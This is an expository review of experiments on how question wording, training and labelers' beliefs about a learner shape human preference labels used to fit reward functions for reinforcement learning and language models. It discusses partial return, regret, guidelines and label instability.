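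In a follow-up, people learned a formula in the delivery game and then labeled clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on partial return carried over to the new game, where 86% of labels matched partial return, compared with 60% in the control group. Training on regret made no difference, with 73% of labels matching regret in both groups.

The researchers attribute this to fatigue. People trained on regret rated the difficulty of concentrating at 2.4 on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"), compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. The difference is significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale. The regret-trained group also rated its ability to work out the biggest possible final score at only 4.6 out of 7, so people may have found that score hard to calculate in an unfamiliar game. The researchers also note that the control group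 already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

### Changing only the question

The most practical change would be to rewrite the sentence above the clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same introduction to the game and then asked each group a different question:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
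- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The researchers proposed several wordings and chose the last two by voting among themselves. They expected "immediate outcomes" to make people follow partial return and "decision-making" to make them follow regret.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised the share of labels matching partial return from 55% to 65%, which was significant at p < 0.05. Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect. The share matching regret was 69%, compared with 70% for people asked only which path they preferred. People may already judge the decisions when asked only for a preference, in which case asking them to do so would change little.

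A clearer question might also make people more careful without changing their standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that their interventions had only taught people more about the rewards. If people had just understood the game better or made fewer mistakes, their labels should have fitted both formulas, partial return and regret, better. Instead, labels fitted regret slightly worse than the control group's did when people were asked about immediate outcomes or trained on partial return. This suggests that people were using a different standard. They may also have been more careful, since labels from people asked about decision-making fitted partial return slightly better than the control group's did.

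### When luck separates a good decision from a good result

So far, every move has had a certain outcome. When luck plays a part, regret compares what the agent chose with the best choice on average:

regret = the sum over all steps of V*(s) − Q*(s, a).

Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward expected after taking action a in situation s and making the best decisions from then on. The formula for change in expected return is the same as before, so its value depends on where the agent actually ends up.

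Suppose the van is in a position worth 42. It can enter a tunnel without penalty and come out, with equal probability, in a position worth 48 or one worth 30. The tunnel is worth 39 on average, so entering it has a regret of 3 however it turns out. In one clip, the van enters and comes out in the better position, so its expected return changes by 48 − 42 = 6. In another clip, it makes the best ordinary move, which has a regret of 0 and a change of 0. If people judge by regret, 95% of labels should favor the ordinary move, but if they judge by change in expected return, over 99% should favor the tunnel clip.

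Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels of this kind to the delivery game and tested three questions with ten people each. They kept the control question and the one about decision-making, and the new question was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped it would draw attention to both the rewards along the path and where the van ended up, which is what change in expected return measures.

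Neither new wording significantly shifted labels towards its intended formula. But people who said which path they preferred to start with gave labels that fitted regret significantly better than the control group's. If this effect is real, a question can change people's labels in a direction researchers don't expect. However, this was one of several comparisons and not the effect the researchers were looking for, so it may well be chance.

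### How much of this could be chance

None of the three statistical tests that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used allows for the correlation between one person's labels.

The table gives the match rates and a rough 95% margin for each difference. The margins assume a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier sample-size calculation, and would be a little narrower where the groups labeled the same pairs.

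| What changed | Formula | Control group | Steered group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | +26.7 (±7) |
| Numbers on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | +19.9 (±7) |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | +21.8 (±14) |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | +6.6 (±14) |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | +26.3 (±13) |
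| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | −0.3 (±14) |
| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | +10.4 (±16) |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | −1.2 (±15) |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | +1.6 (±14) |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | −4.7 (±15) |

The effects of the numbers and of training on partial return are large enough to survive this adjustment, but the effect of training on regret is not. The very uneven exclusions described earlier further weaken the regret comparison.

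The effect of asking about immediate outcomes is also uncertain. It would be clear only if the correlation between one person's labels were below about 0.03, and the correlation is probably higher because people differ in their labeling habits. A 10-point shift from a single sentence would matter a lot in practice, so the experiment is worth repeating with 50 or 100 people in each group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues said in an earlier abstract that all three kinds of change had significant effects. In the April 2026 version they added "for at least one preference model", which is a fairer description of what happened when they changed the question.

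### Do labels that fit better produce a better reward function?

Developers care about a formula's fit mainly because they expect a better fit to produce a better reward function. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided each group's labels into training sets of various sizes and fitted a reward function to each set. They worked out the best way to play under each fitted function and scored that play by the game's true rewards. They called the play near-optimal if its score was at least 90% of the way from random play's score to the best possible score.

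Showing people the numbers usually led to near-optimal play more often, and so did training them on regret. Training them on partial return made the results worse than in the control group, even though it had brought their labels much closer to the formula. (The paper's conclusion credits all the training with better reward functions, but its detailed results include this exception.)

The likely cause is a weakness of partial return that Knox and colleagues had described. Suppose the computer adds 2 to the reward for every step, so that each move adds 1 instead of subtracting 1. In the coin example, A's partial return rises from −1 to 5 and B's from −3 to 3. A is still ahead by 2, so the formula predicts the same labels. But the van now gets more reward the longer it drives, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Labels on segments of equal length can't rule this out. The computer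 also needs pairs in which one segment ends sooner, and only 72 of the 500 pairs in the training experiment did.

Regret doesn't have this problem, because it depends on which decisions are best. Once driving forever becomes the best policy, heading for the goal has high regret, and the formula predicts different labels. Knox and colleagues proved that with unlimited labels for every possible pair, regret always leads to a reward function whose best policies are the right ones, whereas partial return sometimes doesn't.

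Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the explanation by adding 50 pairs in which one segment reached the goal early, which a computer labeled according to partial return. Fits based on partial return then led to near-optimal play more often for every group. The people trained on partial return had therefore probably done what the researchers asked, and the choice of pairs was at least partly at fault.

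Partial return also produced good play from the labels of people trained on *regret*, which seems odd. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that a 2024 proof by several of the same researchers may explain this. When labels follow regret, a computer that fits partial return scores each step by its advantage, which is zero for the best move and negative for any other. An agent that maximizes these scores drives well. But the scores describe good driving on one map, not what a coin or a roadblock is worth, so they may be of little use on another.

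In the experiment on wording, both new questions led to near-optimal play more often than the neutral one, even though the question about decision-making hadn't measurably changed the labels. With tunnels, the question about which path people would start with helped, and the one about decision-making helped only with larger training sets. The researchers judged these results from graphs, without a statistical test. They divided each group's labels in ten ways, which shows how much the results depend on the division but adds no new people. With nine or ten people per group, a few good labelers could account for an improvement.

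### Teaching, or answering a different question?

Someone who says that segment B shows better decision-making, even though it earns less than A, is evaluating the van's driving. A driving examiner does the same when she passes a careful driver who got stuck in traffic and fails a reckless one who arrived early. She may never see either driver again, so she isn't using her verdict to change how they drive. Changing the question from "immediate outcomes" to "decision-making" changes what people evaluate, and they can answer both questions honestly without thinking about a learner.

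But labels based on regret often match those a teacher would give. A teacher would also choose B, because she would want the van to keep heading for the goal. Similarly, in the parking clips, the clean approach that stopped short was the better lesson and may also have shown better driving. When people follow regret without being told to, as they did in the delivery game, they could be judging decisions or teaching. Knox and colleagues had no reason to separate these explanations, because they wanted to predict labels and both explanations predict the same ones.

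The experiments on wording and training provide a little evidence against the idea that labelers are teaching. A labeler who wants the van to drive well should choose B whichever question she is answering, because B is the better lesson either way. If "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" really does lead more people to choose segments like A, then at least some of them are answering the question rather than teaching. The training result is statistically stronger but is weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers had told those people which rule to follow.

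Changing only the question didn't make people switch standards completely. When the question was about immediate outcomes, their labels still depended on how much a segment improved the van's position. Some may have been unwilling to reward a van for driving the wrong way. Others may have reasonably taken "outcomes" to include where the van ended up.

These results also largely fit the view that a label reports quality with some error, because the questions asked about different kinds of quality. Under that view, developers only need to know which kind people are reporting. The results can't show whether people construct their values on the spot, because everyone had learned what each coin, roadblock and sheep was worth. Someone comparing two essays hasn't been taught what each feature is worth, so the question may influence what she values as well as how she applies those values.

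An experimenter who wants to tell teaching from judging decisions needs pairs in which the best decision is a poor lesson. Suppose one clip shows the van reaching the goal in four moves along a road lined with sheep, for a total of 46, and another shows it taking eight moves along an empty road, for a total of 42. The short route has a regret of 0 and the long one a regret of 4, so 98% of labels should favour the short route if people judge decisions by regret. But suppose a labeler believes the learner steers badly and would hit a sheep on one trip in ten. The short route would then earn the learner only about 36 on average, so the long route would be the better lesson. If she believed the learner steered perfectly, she would have no reason to choose the long route, even though the clips and the question were the same.

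## Do beliefs about the learner's ability change the ranking?

A labeler who thinks the van will hit a sheep on one trip in ten may prefer the long road, even if she agrees with everyone else about what a sheep or a move is worth. Dandekar and colleagues propose that preference labels generally depend on such expectations. They wrote a formula for this dependence, worked out how much harm a mistaken expectation can do, and tested whether expectations change people's labels.

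### Valuing an action by what the learner will do next

In their formula, a labeler values an action by the total reward she expects if the learner takes it and then behaves as she believes it will. If Q_belief(s, a) stands for that total, the probability that she picks action a over action b in situation s is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (Q_belief(s, a) − Q_belief(s, b)))).

The number α measures how closely her labels follow these values. When α is zero, she answers at random, and when it is very high, she always picks the action she values more.

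Suppose a safe path is worth 0, and a risky path leads to a decision where the learner gains 10 if it chooses well and loses 10 if it doesn't. A labeler who expects the learner to choose well 90% of the time values the risky path at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. One who expects it to choose well 40% of the time values it at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. With α = 1, the first labeler picks the risky path over 99.9% of the time and the second only 12% of the time. They usually give opposite labels, even though both want the learner to win and know what winning is worth.

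Regret is the special case in which the labeler expects perfect decisions from then on, so under regret the risky path is worth 10 for every learner. If a computer fits regret to the second labeler's answers, it assumes she expects the learner to win on the risky path. She avoids that path because she doubts the learner, but the computer has to explain her choice with a reward function in which winning is worth 2 less than the safe path.

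### How much a mistaken belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also say that a labeler should expect the best behaviour the learner can achieve after training. If the learner can carry out any policy perfectly, she should assume it will act optimally. If it has unreliable motors or too small a neural network, she should judge each action by how well a learner with those limits could do after taking it.

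They then prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief:

lost return ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

Here δ is the difference between the value the labeler gives an action and the value she would give it with the ideal belief. The discount factor γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. With γ = 0.9, it counts 90% as much, and all future steps together count as much as 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 immediate ones.

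A mistaken value changes which action looks best only if the mistake is bigger than the true gap in value between the two actions. Choosing the wrong action therefore reduces value by at most δ each time, and in the worst case the learner chooses wrongly at every step.

In the example with the two paths, suppose the learner chooses well 40% of the time but the labeler believes it's 90%. She values the risky path at 8 when its true value is −2, so δ is 10. With γ = 0.9, the limit on the loss is 100. If the learner comes to the fork only once, at the start, a more precise version of the proof that accounts for how often the learner is in each situation lowers the limit to 10. The actual loss is 2.

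The proof assumes that labels contain no random errors, that the learner stores a separate choice for each situation, and that training produces a policy that follows every label. An appendix extends it to labels with random errors, but not to neural networks, where a label about one situation can change behaviour in others. The proof also considers only one mistaken value in each situation. If a labeler overrates one action by 2 and underrates the alternative by 2, she can pick an action that is almost 4 worse than the alternative.

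The proof applies to a learner that follows every label exactly, and such a learner has few limits for a labeler to allow for. The proof is therefore least informative about more limited learners, for which the labeler's beliefs should matter most. Dandekar and colleagues used a simulation to study those learners.

### A simulated learner near a cliff

The learner had to cross a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal with a reward of 200. Two cliff squares, each with a penalty of 200, lay on the straight line between the start and the goal. The shortest way around takes eight moves and passes beside the cliffs. Keeping one empty square between the learner and the cliffs takes ten.

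On each move, the learner had a fixed probability, called the noise, of moving at random. A learner that walks right past both cliffs has about a 23% chance of stepping into one at noise of 0.5, compared with about 5% at 0.1, so the wider route makes more sense when the noise is higher. A simulated labeler compared recorded walks, assuming the learner would play as well as possible with a certain level of noise. The researchers varied both the true noise and the noise the labeler assumed, and trained the learner directly on the labels.

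The table shows the average return after training. Each column is a learner, and each row is a labeler's belief about it.

| Noise the labeler assumed | True noise 0 | True noise 0.1 | True noise 0.3 | True noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

With no noise, correct beliefs gave a return of 7.92 and the most pessimistic beliefs gave 3.47. With noise of 0.5, correct beliefs gave −7.36. The most optimistic beliefs gave −8.45, because the learner had learned to walk near the cliffs and often fell off. Correct beliefs also did best at noise of 0.3.

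At noise of 0.1, however, the learner earned 3.11 with labels from someone who wrongly assumed no noise, and only 1.47 with labels from someone who assumed the correct amount. The researchers say they collected enough walks to guarantee each learner nearly the best policy possible. But the labels based on a correct belief didn't come close to producing that policy, since the same learner could evidently earn 3.11.

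Being closer to the truth didn't reliably help either. In every column, the worst result came from one of the two middle beliefs. When the true noise was 0.5, assuming 0.1 was worse than assuming none. Averaged over the four learners, a labeler who always knew the true noise would get −0.42, and one who always assumed a perfect learner would get −0.37, which is no real difference. The simulation shows that overconfidence in a very clumsy learner can lead it into danger, but it gives little reason to think that a slightly more accurate belief will produce a better learner.

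### Fast and cautious driving

For the experiment with people, Dandekar and colleagues used clips of a simulated self-driving car. Each participant compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but the car drove faster in one and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Overtaking got the car further but would be a bad idea for a car that might swerve on the way back into its lane.

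The researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video of safe driving, a video of dangerous driving or no video before they started. The safe car obeyed the traffic laws and overtook successfully, while the dangerous one drifted across lanes and crashed into obstacles. People who watched a video then wrote down which skills they thought the car should learn. For each pair of clips, participants gave their preference on a scale, their confidence and their reasons.

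The analysis included 138 of the 259 participants, with 46 in each group. People who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, corrected for multiple comparisons). Cliff's delta, a measure of the size of the difference, was 0.31. Ignoring ties, this means that a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe group about 65% of the time. With groups this small, the true delta could easily be between about 0.1 and 0.5.

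Neither the people who saw the crash video (p = 0.229) nor those who saw the safe-driving video (p = 0.847) differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The study would usually miss a difference half as large as the one between the two videos, so both videos may have had some effect. But most labelers see no video, and the experiment doesn't show that their labels would change if they saw one.

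Cliff's delta also compares people's average answers, so it doesn't give the share of labels that reversed. Without that share, a developer can't use the logistic formula to calculate how far the fitted rewards would move.

### Who and what the analysis left out

The analysis excludes almost half of the participants. The researchers removed 113 people who failed either of two attention checks, in which one car drove normally and the other hit a guardrail or ran a red light. To pass, people had to strongly prefer the good driving and report extreme confidence. Someone who noticed the bad driving but never uses the ends of a scale would have failed. The researchers then removed another eight people at random to make the groups equal in size, which the statistical test doesn't require.

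If about 86 people started in each group, between 53% and 58% of each group passed the checks. So the videos probably didn't cause large differences in how many people failed, though different kinds of people may have failed in each group.

The effect of a second filter is harder to dismiss. The analysis used only answers people gave with extreme confidence. Dandekar and colleagues defend this by saying that, in their experience, low confidence on online platforms often means someone is rushing or has lost interest. That may be right, but people reported their confidence after watching the video, and the video could have changed it.

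As an invented example, suppose someone prefers the fast clip in eight pairs and the cautious clip in seven, and is extremely confident about five of each. The crash video then makes her less sure about three of those five fast choices, but she doesn't change any of them. The analysis would keep two fast choices and five cautious ones, so she would seem to prefer caution 71% of the time. Her labels, which a developer would train on, would be the same.

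Dandekar and colleagues call their analysis conservative because the test makes few assumptions and the correction for multiple comparisons is strict. Neither protects against a filter that the video can influence. Running the same test on all the answers would show whether the result depends on the filter, as would deciding whom to include based on each person's usual confidence, measured before the video.

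### A forecast, a lesson or a scare

Even if the difference is real, people could have become more cautious for more than one reason. The researchers designed the pairs to make people think both about how a learning car might behave in the same situations and about what the car might do after the clip ended. Someone thinking about how the car learns might choose the clip that would teach it better, while someone thinking about what happens next might just be predicting an accident. If the clips ended with the car safely parked, there would be little left to predict, so any remaining effect of the video would be better evidence that people were trying to teach.

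Every group read that its answers would help improve the car, so the study varies beliefs about the learner but not whether people are teaching. Adding groups that only rate the clips would test both.

Watching a crash may also make people think about danger in general, whatever they believe about this car. To check that the videos had changed beliefs, the researchers had GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in what people wrote about the skills the car needed. Ratings were lower after the crash video. But the question was about the car, so people would have written about it even if the crash had made them nervous about all driving. If people who watched a human driver crash became just as cautious, beliefs about the learner couldn't be the main explanation.

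The researchers also asked whether people would be willing to ride in a self-driving car. The crash group contained the largest share of those who said no. If people answered after watching the video, the video may have affected their attitude to self-driving cars in general. If they answered before it, the groups already differed in a way that could make the crash group more cautious.

### Is allowing for the learner's limits a bias?

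Whether a labeler should allow for the learner's limits depends on how developers will use her labels. Labels that suit a clumsy learner can make that learner perform better, but they can limit a more capable learner trained on them later.

There is good evidence for the first part. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that designers should often give a limited agent goals that differ from their own. In one of their simulations, a bird searched three corridors for worms and could see a worm only when it was on the same square. When the designers rewarded it only for eating worms, it ate fewer than one per 100,000 moves. A bird that moved at random ate about 600. When the designers also rewarded the first bird for doing things it hadn't done recently, it searched the corridors systematically and ate about 7,450. A bird that could keep track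 of where it had already looked ate about 11,530.

Rewarding variety led the bird to eat more worms, which was what the designers wanted, even though they didn't value variety itself. Sorg and colleagues found these rewards by trying out many reward functions in simulation, which a labeler comparing two clips can't do. In another of their experiments, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a certain number of moves ahead. Special rewards helped at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight moves ahead, far enough to reach any worm, the special rewards were no better than the plain reward for eating.

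A teacher also needs to know the learner's limits. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies teachers who demonstrate a task to a learner with its own constraints, such as squares it must avoid. If the teacher demonstrates the best route and the learner can't follow it, the learner copies it as closely as it can, which may work badly. A teacher who knows the constraints can choose a route the learner can follow, and so never gets a worse result than one who ignores them. A teacher who doesn't know the constraints and gets no feedback from the learner generally can't do better than one who ignores them.

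The case against making allowances is that the learner may change while the labels stay in the dataset. Suppose an engineer collects labels for the learner with noise of 0.5, fixes its motors, and then trains it on the old labels. Its return will be 3.47, whereas labels that assumed a perfect learner would have given it 7.92. A reward function fitted to labels that make allowances has the same problem, because it mixes what people want with what one learner could do at the time.

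Experts make related mistakes when they write reward functions by hand. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched experts do this and found signs of overfitting, which means tuning something so closely to one set of conditions that it works poorly in others. The experts also tended to judge each action by itself, although the learning algorithms maximize the total reward over many actions. If experts who can test their rewards make these mistakes, labelers who can't are unlikely to adjust very precisely for a learner's limits.

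### Separating goals from expectations

Developers may not have to choose between the two kinds of label if they can separate what a labeler wants from what she expects. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a formula for doing this. It scores a segment by its bootstrapped return:

bootstrapped return = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n + V(end).

V(end) is whatever the labeler believes will follow the segment, whether or not that belief is correct. The computer fits the rewards and V as separate functions. They can be distinguished because a reward counts whenever a segment passes through a situation, while V counts only where a segment stops.

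In the example with two paths, the doubtful labeler gives a V of −2 to the ending of a clip that stops just as the learner enters the risky path. In longer clips, she sees the learner go on to win, and her labels show that winning is worth 10. With enough clips of both kinds, the computer can record −2 as her expectation and 10 as the reward. Developers can then discard V and train the learner on the rewards. If the learner's actions often go wrong, this training can steer it towards the safe path without the labeler having to allow for those mistakes in her labels.

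Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers a reward function that matches the labeler's goals, even when her beliefs are wrong. The proof assumes that she pictures the future in one consistent way, and that no segment affects the very distant future on average. In simulations, they also used an algorithm to recover the rewards from choices made by labelers with false beliefs. Real datasets pool many people, who may have different beliefs about the learner, and one person's beliefs may change as she watches it. A single V can't represent these differences and changes. The formula also treats labels as judgements of how things will turn out, so it wouldn't recover the goals of a labeler who picks a worse clip because it makes a better lesson.

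### Telling labelers what the learner can do

Dandekar and colleagues recommend bringing labelers' beliefs closer to the learner's real ability. Developers could tell labelers about known limits, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, but this works only if labelers can see what those limits imply. Alternatively, developers could alternate between labeling and training and show labelers recordings of the current learner before each round, where the only extra work would be making the recordings.

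The second method's recordings show what the learner can do now, but the researchers say the ideal belief is about what it can do after training. Someone who watches a beginner crash may prefer manoeuvres that suit a beginner, and those labels will be out of date once the learner improves. In the simulation, underestimating a perfect learner reduced return by up to 6.21, while overestimating the clumsiest one reduced it by at most 3.55. Developers who show recordings of early attempts should therefore also say how much they expect the learner to improve, and replace old labels as it improves.

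A single video is also a poor guide to ability. The crash video would look the same whether the car crashes on every trip or on one in a thousand. Labelers would learn more from a crash rate and a random sample of drives. Dandekar and colleagues also recommend representative samples because a company can get bolder labels by hiding its car's failures, or more cautious ones by showing only crashes. They regard this as manipulation because it undermines the labelers' autonomy and makes the labels less reliable.

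Nobody has yet shown that this advice produces a better learner. The videos in the driving study changed people's answers, but the study had no real learner for the videos to represent accurately or inaccurately. Dandekar and colleagues leave testing with a learner trained on people's labels to later work. In such a test, researchers could give one group of labelers an accurate description of the learner and another group no description, train a separate learner on each group's labels, and compare the number of crashes.

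## Do labels for language models depend on the request in the same way?

Results from grids and driving clips may not carry over to the labels that train language models. A van that leaves its route to collect coins can do well by one standard and badly by another, but such standards are less likely to disagree about a single written answer. People who label written answers also usually work from guidelines that define what counts as better.

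### One answer at a time

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues raise the problem of single answers themselves. Most RLHF for language models treats an answer as one step, where partial return and regret agree, as noted earlier. Partial return is then just the answer's reward, r, and regret is V* − r, where V* is the reward for the best possible answer to the prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, V* cancels out:

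regret of B − regret of A = (V* − r_B) − (V* − r_A) = r_A − r_B.

Suppose the best possible answer is worth 9, A is worth 8 and B is worth 6. A's partial return is 2 higher than B's, and its regret is 2 lower (1 versus 3). Either way, the logistic formula predicts that 88% of labels will favour A. Asking about outcomes instead of decisions should therefore make little difference.

The distinction matters again in longer conversations. An assistant that opens with a clarifying question hasn't helped the user yet, but the question may have been the best response. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be most useful for tasks like this, although as far as they know, developers don't yet widely train models on multi-turn interactions.

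However, the objection doesn't apply to teaching. A teacher may choose the worse answer because of how it will affect the learner's answers to other prompts, and a model trained on single answers will still have other prompts to answer. Suppose a user asks when a small town's bridge opened. Answer A gives a year with no source, and the year happens to be right. Answer B gives no year, only a note that the date is uncertain and directions for looking it up. A is more useful to someone who only wants the date, but a labeler who worries that the model will learn to guess may still choose B, even though each answer is a single step.

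### What guidelines settle

Guidelines could prevent this by telling labelers which answer to choose, but companies differ in how much they leave to the labelers' judgment. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) point out that OpenAI selected labelers partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

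Guidelines are also part of the request, and they can change. In 2022, as mentioned earlier, Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Suppose one answer solves most of the user's problem but contains a false claim, while another is accurate and less useful. A labeler who followed both sets of instructions could prefer the useful answer in training and the accurate one in the evaluation. She would have reversed her label because she was answering a different question, without any change in her values or any wish to teach. (The two stages involved different answers, so they can't show how many labels the change reversed.)

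In a study published in 2022, Paul Röttger and colleagues also tested how labels change with the instructions. Some guidelines invite the labeler's own view, for example on whether a post is hateful. Others ask labelers to set their own views aside and all apply one standard, such as a platform's detailed content rules. This study too concerns what people are asked to judge, not whether they are trying to teach.

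The kind of guideline affects what disagreement means. If 60% of people prefer A when asked for their own view, the other 40% may have different values. If everyone is asked to apply the same rule, the 40% have probably misread the rule or the answers. The logistic formula gives a reward difference of ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the fitted reward which kind of disagreement produced it.

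### Is the dog large, or does it break the rule?

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people report the same facts when they are also judging whether someone has broken a rule. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for forum comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 people on Mechanical Turk label each item in each condition.

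One group said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted a violation if a person said any of the features was present. The other group read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then picked the features that justified their answer. If people applied the rules mechanically, both methods should have produced about the same number of violations.

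People found fewer violations when they were judging the rule. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups gave significantly different labels to 37.8% of the meal photos, and to 63% of the meal photos whose features people often disagreed about.

Of the four kinds of item, forum comments are the most like a chatbot's answers. Only 3.5% of comments received significantly different labels, and a test at the 5% level could flag that many by chance. The average difference for comments was still significant, but much smaller than for meals and dogs.

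Part of the gap could come from how the researchers counted violations. Suppose people wrongly say yes to 5% of questions about features. An item with none of three features then has a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of getting at least one wrong yes, compared with 5% for a single question. Balagopalan and colleagues also compared the features one at a time, and people judging the rule reported 11 of the 12 less often, so the counting method is less likely to explain the whole gap. But those people were picking reasons for a verdict, and someone who has just decided that a meal is allowed has little reason to mention its sugar.

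The researchers checked several other explanations. They told another group what the features were for, such as judging whether a comment was "respectful", but its labels still differed from those of the group asked whether items broke the rule. Asking whether an item complied with the rule instead of broke it made no significant difference, and neither did asking about the features before the verdict.

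Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the item the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone. A person who weighs the two kinds of mistake should find a violation only if its probability is above

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation).

The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 67% if a false accusation is twice as bad as the other mistake. At the 67% threshold, someone who is 60% sure that a dog counts as large would call it large but decide that it doesn't break the rule.

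This resembles teaching, because people would be choosing their answers partly for the consequences. But the consequences are for the person being judged, and the experiment didn't vary whether an AI would learn from the answers. It is therefore evidence that asking a different question changes the labels people give.

The researchers also trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on people's verdicts about the rules. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to find violations where people hadn't. On average, accuracy fell by about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. This shows that a developer can't safely collect answers to one question and use them for the other. It doesn't show that verdicts are better labels in general, because a model has an advantage when it is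 tested on the same question it was trained on.

### When the principles agree and the labeler doesn't

Guidelines for chatbots are usually vaguer than a ban on large dogs. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats each preference label as an act of interpretation, in which the labeler works out what the user's request involves, decides which principles apply and settles any conflict between them. Buyl and colleagues call the freedom this gives labelers "alignment discretion" and tried to measure how people use it.

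The researchers analysed two public datasets of people's comparisons between chatbot answers, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project, including "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of answers, GPT-4o judged which answer, if either, followed each principle better. The researchers counted the principles as agreeing if at least one favoured one answer and none favoured the other.

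Labelers chose the other answer in 28.9% of these cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4% in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The principles count as agreeing even if only one favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither. The labelers also weren't asked to follow this list, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the answers. GPT-4o's own overall choices went against the principles less than 1% of the time, but that mostly shows that its judgments were consistent with each other.

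Ordinary disagreement could also account for much of this. If every pair were equally hard, the 73% agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors would mean each contractor departed from the more common answer about 16% of the time. The PKU figure is slightly below that 16%, and the Anthropic figure would correspond to two labelers agreeing about 59% of the time. Some labelers may have rejected the favoured answer to teach the model something, but the datasets don't record their reasons.

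The PKU data are better evidence about the request because they include separate labels for which answer is better overall, which is more helpful and which is safer. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how often each prevailed when it conflicted with another, using the same logistic formula as reward fitting. The order based on the helpfulness labels differed from the order based on the overall labels for 25.6% of the 210 pairs of principles (about 54), and the order based on the safety labels differed for 32.1% (about 67).

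So the question changes which principles appear to matter most, even when people compare the same answers. The dataset's designers presumably wanted this, since they collected the labels separately. Buyl and colleagues also suggest that people asked for an overall preference prioritized helpfulness. That may be right, but the gap between the percentages is weak evidence, because each has a standard error of about 4 points.

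Buyl and colleagues then checked whether trained models reproduced the labelers' priorities in the Anthropic data. Two reward models trained on the labels put 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles in a different order from the labelers. The language models trained with those reward models put 71% and 44% of the pairs in a different order, which was no better than before the training. By this measure, the reward models largely reproduced the labelers' priorities, but the language models did not. However, the researchers had the language models choose between existing answers, so they could have missed changes in the answers the models write.

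### One greeting, three scores

Labels can also vary when the question and the answers stay the same. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Bijean Ghafouri and colleagues borrow the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. He concluded that many of them had no stable opinion to report. Someone who constructs a preference on the spot at least responds to something in the question, whereas a non-attitude carries no information about what the person values.

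Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in PRISM, a dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot replies. One user wrote "Hello", and the chatbot greeted them warmly and asked how it could help. The user scored this same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four others looked like confusion or carelessness, such as a high score for a reply that only repeated the user's words, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

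The scores show that some answers are unstable, but the classification of those answers is less certain. The researchers generally called inconsistent scores non-attitudes when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer a reply, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries in that category. A user might still have had a reason, for example if a stock greeting seemed fine at first but irritating the third time.

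The 44 cases also aren't enough to estimate how common such instability is, because the researchers don't report how many identical exchanges people scored consistently. They started with 136 inconsistent pairs, but in 70 of them the chatbot had given different replies to the same prompt, and different replies can deserve different scores.

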